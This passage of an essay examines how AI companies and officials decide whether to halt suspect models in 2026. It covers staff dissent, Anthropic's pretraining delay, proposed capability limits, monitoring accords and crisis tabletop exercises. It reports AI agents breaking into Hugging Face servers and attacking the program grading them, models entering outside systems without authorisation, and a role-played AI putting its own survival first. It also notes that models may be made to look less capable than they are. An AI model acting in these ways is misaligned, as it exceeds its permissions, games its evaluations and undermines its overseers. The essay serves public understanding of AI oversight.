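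Equity gives employees a financial reason to keep quiet, separate from any group feeling. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public about AI. He had been there for four months and gave up his equity by leaving, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Someone with several years' worth of equity would have more to lose. Allison's bargaining model explains this kind of silence better than groupthink does, and having a devil's advocate at every meeting would not end it.

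Secrecy is harder to assess. The companies guard details of their models from competitors, so staff can consult fewer outsiders. But OpenAI, unlike Kennedy's advisers, has let an outside group examine its work. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Open disagreement in 2026

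Many employees have spoken up. Coxon wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

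In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development.

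The letter is good evidence that people can express concern, but weaker evidence that they can defy their employers. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked a government to act, and the letter required nothing immediate of the companies. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted to be able to have a pause later, but did not want one now.

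Even with this support from the top, nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) are anonymous in a copy of the list saved on 28 July, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have feared for their careers, and others may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

By November the disagreement was about the companies' own decisions. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. People willing to talk to a journalist may not be typical, so the article cannot show how common each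 view is, but it does show that some people at these companies reject the official plan and tell someone.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made that riskier. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that they had followed the norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, though he considered that communication part of his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

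Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published the details. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. If they cannot tell which conversations are allowed, careful employees will have fewer conversations, even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals.

### Silence or dissent without effect

Silence does not seem to be the main problem on the general question of whether AI is dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. When the chief scientist says this in public, a junior researcher reveals little by agreeing.

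It is less clear that such warnings change decisions. Dozens of members of Congress called for action after Coxon's resignation, but Solender found that they had few definite plans and that Republican leaders showed little urgency. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic mentioned a delay to pretraining. Staff pressure may have contributed to these changes, but the companies' leaders had already expressed the same fears, so they might have made them anyway.

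An organisation can make dissent ineffective by welcoming it. James Thomson, a former White House official, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). George Ball, who had compared a surprise attack on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, later argued against escalation in Vietnam, and the government treated him as its in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues feel that they had heard the other side, while the war continued to grow. *AI 2027* imagines a similar case, in which the worried researchers brief the committee in full and still lose the vote.

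Employees are more likely to stay silent about specific evidence, such as an odd test result or a weakness in the monitoring of an unreleased model, than about AI's general dangers. An employee can say publicly that AI might kill everyone without disclosing a company secret, but cannot publish the test result. The result may also embarrass a team or delay a launch. A committee deciding whether to stop a suspect system needs such evidence, and general warnings are a poor substitute.

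The two failures need different remedies. Clear rules about what staff may tell outside evaluators, and a direct route from researchers to the board, would help specific evidence reach decision-makers. To give dissent some effect, a company could agree in advance to suspend a system when certain objections are raised, until somebody answers them in writing. Worried researchers could then get a system suspended without first winning a majority.

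## The AI slowdown decisions of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of two frontier AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, said that they had held back some training themselves, whereas worried researchers usually have to persuade someone else to stop. Anthropic's decision is the better documented and the closest real case so far to the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, although it concerned a model that did not exist yet and the committee's vote was about one already under suspicion.

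### Calls to slow down, a lawsuit and an accord

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

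He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone. Studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a stronger case than most earlier calls for a pause because it includes a use for the extra time. His estimate is also a standard for judging what followed, and no company has yet announced a delay of anything like a year.

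In July Amodei had signed the employees' letter on pacing AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), its signatories believed that the tools for slowing AI research did not yet exist. His September plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Its reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

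Amodei warned that parts of the second step would be "legally challenging". Six days later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more for less. A company that decides alone to slow down normally faces much less legal risk. The suit may fail, but it gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer separate decisions, which leave each company unsure whether the others will also slow down.

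On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the signatories accepted:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from getting into other people's computers.
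2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the others and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

None of these four layers limits how fast a company may go. The accord created no legal duties either, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team alone would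 not have been enough, and much would depend on whether the auditor and the board committee could make executives act on such warnings.

### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that the delay was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

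The delay covers one very large training run. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers keep all the models they already have. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists several other steps that Amodei disclosed in the same essay:

- Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in earlier months.
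- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.
- It has limited the internal use of one frontier model until it has done more tests.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using the model for research on more capable ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes these steps as a first attempt to follow rules that Amodei would like Congress to pass. The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and let the government block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

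The steps came while AI development was accelerating rapidly. METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A company working at twice its former speed could lose six weeks and still be far ahead of its old schedule.

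### Who decided, and what would let work resume

The questions that *AI 2027* suggested for past crises also apply to this decision, and several have only partial answers.

In his paragraph on the delay, Amodei wrote "we recently decided" without saying whether "we" meant the executives, the board or a wider group. Two months earlier he had signed an accord under which an independent board committee should oversee safety controls, but he didn't mention one there. He also didn't say whether anyone argued against the delay or wanted a longer one. Many employees doubted that the strongest internal models could be safely released, so some may have pressed for the delay. Historians have tapes of such arguments from the Cuban missile crisis, but for this decision they have only a single paragraph by the person with the most authority in the company.

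The evidence is also thin. Anthropic made a significant admission in judging that its alignment and security fell short of what the next model would need, but the announcement includes no test result or measure of the gap. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems without authorisation. Amodei's "no incident" statement means only that such cases did not cause this delay.

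Time pressure was much lower than it had been for Kennedy or Petrov. Nobody had to decide within minutes or days, and both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down dated from the summer. The exact date of the decision would still be useful, because "recently" could mean before or after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, following a sale that raised $81 billion.

Anthropic's stated plan reverses the usual default. OpenBrain was to keep using Agent-4 unless a majority voted to stop, whereas Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Those who want to go ahead therefore have to show that the work is good enough. This may be a weak safeguard, because the company judges its own progress and the announcement names no threshold. With a start date already public and computers waiting, the company could declare itself satisfied with whatever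 it has achieved by then. A written standard, set before the work began, would be harder to reinterpret.

Rivals have not matched the delay, but OpenAI may have paused earlier. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as writing that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They named no outsider who had verified this. If both accounts are accurate, two close competitors each held back for a while without a promise from the other, although the prisoner's dilemma suggests they should not. Neither gave up much, though, and each may have expected a pause to help its reputation or avert a worse accident.

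It will be hard to tell later whether Anthropic chose well. If the next model behaves safely, the extra six weeks may have helped, or the model might have been safe anyway. Outsiders cannot be sure that the run would otherwise have begun in November. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and needed its computers for the later stages of training. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone would blow the whistle. Neither claimed inside information. The embedded evaluators might be able to settle this by checking the company's training schedules from before the announcement.

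### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". He argues that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between about 12 and 23 per cent of the lead over Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project asked a different question and got a very different figure. Lifland reports that its model gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because research continues while the large run waits, so the run can start later with better methods. The table gives the group's estimates for the delay and the two waiting periods, which are medians of very wide ranges.

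| Measure | How much later AI could do top-level AI research | How much later AI could do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept throughout the coming acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days (for dangerous capabilities in general) | |

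Keeping each new model out of AI research for two weeks slows progress more than a longer delay to a single training run, because the wait recurs with every model and affects the research itself. If AI is what makes AI research so fast, each wait slows everything that comes after it, which a single late training run does not do.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Anthropic might lose customers and prestige from a six-week delay that hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. They seem to differ over how much of the lost time research can recover, since Amodei expects to recover far less than all of it. But he may mean when the next model arrives, while Lifland means when AI gains certain abilities, which might come with a later model.

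Neither figure measures how much safer the delay will make the model. A hundred people working for six weeks do nearly 12 person-years of work. If that work closes a known security hole, it could be very valuable even if the schedule hardly changes. The AI Futures Project's larger objection is that the alignment problem will take many years to solve, not one or two. No American lead over China is that long, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz also doubts that careful work and moderate caution by each company can make the risks as small as Amodei says. Both support much of Amodei's proposed legislation.

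The disagreement over how long alignment will take matters more than the one over dates. A series of modest delays by the leading companies might provide enough time if alignment needs a year or two of hard work, but would mainly offer practice if it needs a decade. Lifland sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice. An organisation that has never held back a model may find that it doesn't know how, as the Strategic Air Command found when nobody thought of cancelling a routine flight.

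### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise over time as safety methods improved and people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it.

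The idea resembles the scheme agreed at Asilomar, which matched stricter containment to riskier experiments. Biologists could sort their experiments by the organisms and genes involved. AI companies need some comparable way to say how capable a model is, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one on 22 November. It is called perplexity, and it measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually give its logarithm, which they call the loss:

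loss = ln(perplexity)

According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI measures its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to very large differences in ability, so a limit on loss would have to be precise.

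Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and two objections. The first was that each company tests its models on its own code, so their scores cannot be compared, and a score of 0.76 at one company might be equivalent to 0.80 at another. The second was that pretraining is only the first stage. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well on set tasks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have treated them as equals, but Anthropic's internal index of capability rates them 127 and 142.5.

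Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". The worry has some basis, because a model rewarded for high scores may learn to pursue them by any means. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked the program that was grading them.

An outside evaluator could remove the first problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The second is harder to solve because it would require measuring what a finished model can do, and a developer may be able to make a model look less capable than it is. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than tie progress to judgements about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Computing power is easier to measure than the adequacy of safeguards, which he thinks will be disputed as long as the science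 of assessing AI risk is so immature.

OpenAI's proposal would also require rivals to agree to limit their own products, which is close to what the September lawsuit accuses them of doing. A government could remove that difficulty by imposing the limits or authorising the talks. The accord signed in September does neither, although it leaves open the possibility that its measures could become law.

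### The comparison with the gene-splicing pause

Journalists have compared AI with the recombinant DNA moratorium since the open letter of 2023. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) described the biologists' letter as a first in the history of science, and said that the same thing had happened again half a century later. The comparison fits 2026 better in one way, because Amodei, like Berg and Cohen, was asking for restraint in work that he could do himself, while most people who signed the 2023 letter were not.

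But Anthropic's delay is more like Berg's decision in 1971 to postpone his own experiment with the monkey virus than like the moratorium of 1974. Nobody else had to follow Berg, and almost three years passed before a group of leading scientists asked the whole field to stop. AI companies have much less time to move from one company's delay to an industry-wide one, by Amodei's own estimate of when a swarm of agents might cause catastrophic damage.

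Having fewer actors seems to make a pause easier to arrange in AI than it was in DNA research, but it also makes cheating more tempting and more damaging. Many laboratories could have used the new DNA method, while only a few companies can train a frontier model. Executives of most of the American ones met in September, but they did not agree to slow down, and the Chinese developers were not there. With so few companies, each has more to gain if the others stop. A single leading company that ignored an AI pause would also defeat most of its purpose, whereas the 1974 moratorium could survive cheating by one obscure laboratory, because the likely result was a minor paper.

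The biggest difference is in the commercial stakes. Berg's colleagues risked delaying some publications. By contrast, Axios reported in July that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market and a record third of the country's wealth were tied to expectations about AI. A long halt could damage the savings of people who have never used a chatbot, so any government would find it hard to impose one. Short delays may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. That gives no sign that investors punished the company, though it doesn't show that they welcomed the news, since newly listed shares move for many reasons. In September Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

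Neither pause had the force of law. Public grants and the need to publish gave the biologists other reasons to comply, but AI companies have private money and publish much less. Nobody inspected the biologists' laboratories in 1974, whereas Anthropic now has embedded evaluators who are supposed to verify that it keeps its commitments. They can report a breach but have no power to prevent one.

The biologists also had to show others the rules under which they would resume. Because the rules were public, other biologists could object when a later draft weakened them. Anthropic could invite similar scrutiny by publishing, before January, the standard its next model has to meet.

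## Rehearsed AI crises and how players decided

Anthropic has not published the arguments behind its delay, but researchers can stage similar choices and watch people argue about them. In a tabletop exercise, organisers give each player the role of an official, an executive or sometimes the AI itself. A facilitator presents invented news in stages, and the players have a limited time at each stage to decide what to do. In some exercises their decisions change what happens next, while in others every group gets the same news whatever it decides.

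### An attack nobody could trace

RAND staff ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine AI crisis scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who acted as the president's senior national security officials and had to recommend a response. The facilitator played the national security adviser.

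Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts.

In the first stage, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. All four groups discussed whether China had done it. The answer mattered because the responses they favoured were incompatible.

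| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The players wanted more information before choosing, but they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards a more aggressive response. This combination is dangerous because the attacker in the scenario was an AI, and a group that confronted China in the first week would have needed its help in the second. Many of Kennedy's advisers made a similar mistake when they assumed that Moscow had ordered the shooting down of a U-2, when a local Soviet commander had made the decision.

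Players also looked for measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second stage, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories, and nobody knew what their goals were. Every group tried to fight back but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of energy. Every group also wanted to work with China and thought the two governments should set up a private channel before any such crisis.

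Smith and colleagues do not report any group recommending a pause in AI development. In every session, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted plans to keep research going during an attack. Their argument resembles the case for continuing in *AI 2027*, but they made it after an AI attack. However, the facilitator had asked them how to respond to an attack, so they may never have considered a pause directly.

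### Missing plans and means

All four groups wanted to shut down the systems most at risk and doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first. They would also have needed help from the companies that made and ran the equipment, some of them foreign. Players in one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise the shutdown. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

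*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded and publicly backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether this was one. They also couldn't reliably test the model themselves, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting their own failure and damaging a company they regarded as a national asset.

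In the second stage, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer then helped little. This scenario involved criminals misusing AI rather than misalignment, but relying on the developer would be at least as awkward if the question were whether its model had bad aims.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise closer to the committee's problem in *AI 2027*. At a symposium in Washington in April 2025, players representing American agencies and foreign governments received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI company might have lost control of a system, and later saw signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that a plan covering all of them seemed impossible.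 The institute lists the questions players struggled with, including how to verify the intelligence, but does not say what they decided, so the exercise with the most relevant premise provides very little evidence about the decision.

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They are focusing mainly on educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that would follow. This planning is useful to the companies, but it doesn't give them practice in deciding to stop a suspect model. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios", which may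 include that decision, but gave no results. Anthropic declined to comment.

### Games with rivals in the room

The players in RAND's four sessions all belonged to one government, so they could discuss China but not negotiate with it. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, rivals play against each other. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. A three-hour version exists, although Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said of attempts to shorten it that "it just doesn't work".

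The game grew out of a free-form role-play, and *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew lessons from the role-play's first 30 events. The game's three lead facilitators later reviewed the games played between September 2020 and July 2024, and an independent party questioned them about what they had learned. The facilitators had seen far more games than any player, but their lessons depend on what they noticed and remembered. A log of each team's choices would show how often teams raced, paused or made agreements.

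The AI Futures Project has its own exercise, which Kokotajlo and colleagues offer to run for other groups. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, in which each 30-minute round represented a few months. One player was the American president, another represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined the AI's values. It was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

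A human playing the AI can respond to whatever the other players try, unlike a fixed script. But Adler admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, so the game may make such an AI look easier to defeat than it would be.

Someone who played two other sessions described opposite results. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. The player thought that China had much less leverage than the United States. That is plausible, but two sessions are too few to establish it, especially since the AI's goals are drawn at random and may have been worse in the second. The setup also made the government worried in both sessions, so they are evidence about what a pause might achieve, but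 not about whether a real president would want one.

### Exercises compared with the Kennedy tapes

No government has yet had to deal with AI agents spreading out of control, so it is useful to see how experienced officials react to a simulated case. But the organisers' choice of facts affects what players ask for. RAND's scenario already had the government considering military action and a shutdown of digital systems, and players unsurprisingly discussed both. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological scenario from the same series, in which the proposals included better disease surveillance. RAND's note-takers were also looking specifically for capabilities and plans that players wanted. The resulting lists are useful for preparation, but they are weak evidence of how likely a group is to stop an AI system.

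The players also have nothing at stake, so they probably feel less pressure to continue than real executives would. They may also believe alarms too easily, because anyone who joins an AI crisis exercise expects something to go wrong. Petrov, by contrast, had good reason to think that an attack on any given night was very unlikely.

Two hours is also a very short time. Kennedy's advisers needed two days to move from bombing towards a blockade, so a two-hour exercise based on their first morning would probably have ended with a recommendation to bomb. RAND's players got a second stage and a chance to review their earlier choices, but by then they had new facts to deal with and hadn't had a night to think over the original ones.

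The Kennedy tapes are better evidence of how a group reaches a decision, because they record who said what and when. Smith and colleagues mostly report what "participants" wanted across the sessions, without giving votes or each group's final recommendation. They also changed the scenario slightly between sessions, so the groups did not all face exactly the same problem.

But RAND can repeat its scenario, unlike a real crisis, and Smith and colleagues suggest future sessions in which players might trace the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those sessions with the first four would help show whether investing in these capabilities changes decisions, provided the organisers kept everything else the same.

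### A more informative exercise

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends experimental wargaming to study how AI might influence nuclear decisions. It suggests testing subtle changes, such as in how information reaches people, how confident they are in predictions and how much time they have. Researchers could study a vote to stop an AI system in the same way. Every group would consider the same suspect system and the same rival two months behind. Half the groups, chosen at random, would be told that the warning test wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound systems, and the other half that it wrongly flags 1 per cent. If both halves voted much the same way, the strength of the evidence probably did not decide the vote.

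Some groups should also get a system that is actually safe. Otherwise players can assume the alarm is real, and the organisers can count only how often groups wrongly continued, not how often they stopped unnecessarily.

For each session, the organisers should publish:

- each player's private estimate of the chance that the system is misaligned, before and after the discussion
- the information players asked for, and whether they delayed a decision to get it
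- every vote, with the player's role and written reasons
- any contact with rivals, and whether it came before or after the vote
- any option that players wanted but lacked, and whether they were missing a plan, the legal authority or the technical means
- a full transcript, with names removed so that serving officials can speak freely.

They would need many more than four groups. Suppose two groups see strong evidence and vote to stop, while two others see weak evidence and vote to continue. The evidence might not explain the split, because the two groups that stopped might have done so whatever they saw. There are six ways to choose which two groups see the strong evidence, so the same result would occur by chance one time in six. With ten groups, five for each version, an equally clean split would occur by chance only one time in 252.

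Real results would be less clear-cut. If half the groups stopped when the evidence was weak and 80 per cent stopped when it was strong, the organisers would need about 40 groups for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more sessions than RAND ran in a year across all nine scenarios.

Private estimates are much easier to collect. RAND's four sessions could have produced 50 of them before anyone spoke, enough to give a rough idea of how differently people read the same evidence. Learning how committee debate affects those estimates would still require the larger number of groups.

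## Hindsight, selection and legend in accounts of near misses

Unlike the players in an exercise, everyone who studies a real crisis already knows that the world survived. They get much of their information from people who took part, and they tend to study the few incidents that became famous.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more foreseeable to people who know it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes three experiments that measured this effect.

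In the first experiment, students in Israel read descriptions, about 150 words long, of unfamiliar events such as Britain's war against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true. Each group read a different outcome, so three of them were told something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the facts in the description.

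| Outcome of the war | Estimate by students who did not know the outcome | Estimate by students who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, which used four events, the estimate rose, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts they thought important. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

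In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and then had to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those of the 94 who knew the outcome overestimated what the others had foreseen by 8.7 points.

Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants in another study estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Months later, when asked to recall their estimates, they remembered higher probabilities than they had actually given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for the rest. Someone who took part in a crisis may therefore honestly misremember how dangerous it seemed at the time.

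Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists three. Chen and colleagues found the hindsight effect again in a 2021 study of 890 people, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation, but studies in 2024 and 2025 did not. The effect is probably real, though it may not appear with every group or procedure.

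Hindsight makes the warnings before a disaster look obvious, and it makes safety in a near miss look assured because people know the outcome was survival. Both effects can shape how people read about the Cuban missile crisis. Readers who know that Khrushchev gave way may underestimate the risk of Kennedy's blockade. They may also think analysts were careless to dismiss Bejucal, where Soviet warheads are now known to have been stored, although the site's single fence was a real reason for doubt.

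### When survival feels like success

People also draw the wrong lesson from lucky escapes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure, and argue that organisations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In one study, participants rated the manager of a space project that escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose project succeeded, and much higher than one whose project failed. In a second set of experiments, participants who learned about earlier near misses chose riskier options than those who did not. They felt safer, although the calculated risk was no lower.

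How people describe a near miss seems to affect how much they prepare for the next one. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguish disasters that did not happen from disasters that almost happened. A family whose house survived a hurricane could see it either way. People who see a disaster that did not happen tend to prepare less, while those who see one that almost happened tend to prepare more.

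The planners of Castle Bravo made the first kind of judgement when they dropped evacuations because the previous large test had seemed harmless. These experiments also support telling nuclear near misses as frightening stories, because such stories may keep people careful. But a frightening story can be wrong about why disaster was avoided, and people may then protect the wrong safeguard.

### Robert Kennedy's book and Petrov's fame

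For about two decades, most of what the public knew about the ExComm came from people who had worked for President Kennedy. The best-known account was Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*. According to Morgan, Robert Kennedy drafted it to help his presidential campaign, and Theodore Sorensen edited it heavily for publication after Kennedy's assassination in 1968. It presents the president and his brother as heroes who made the Soviets back down.

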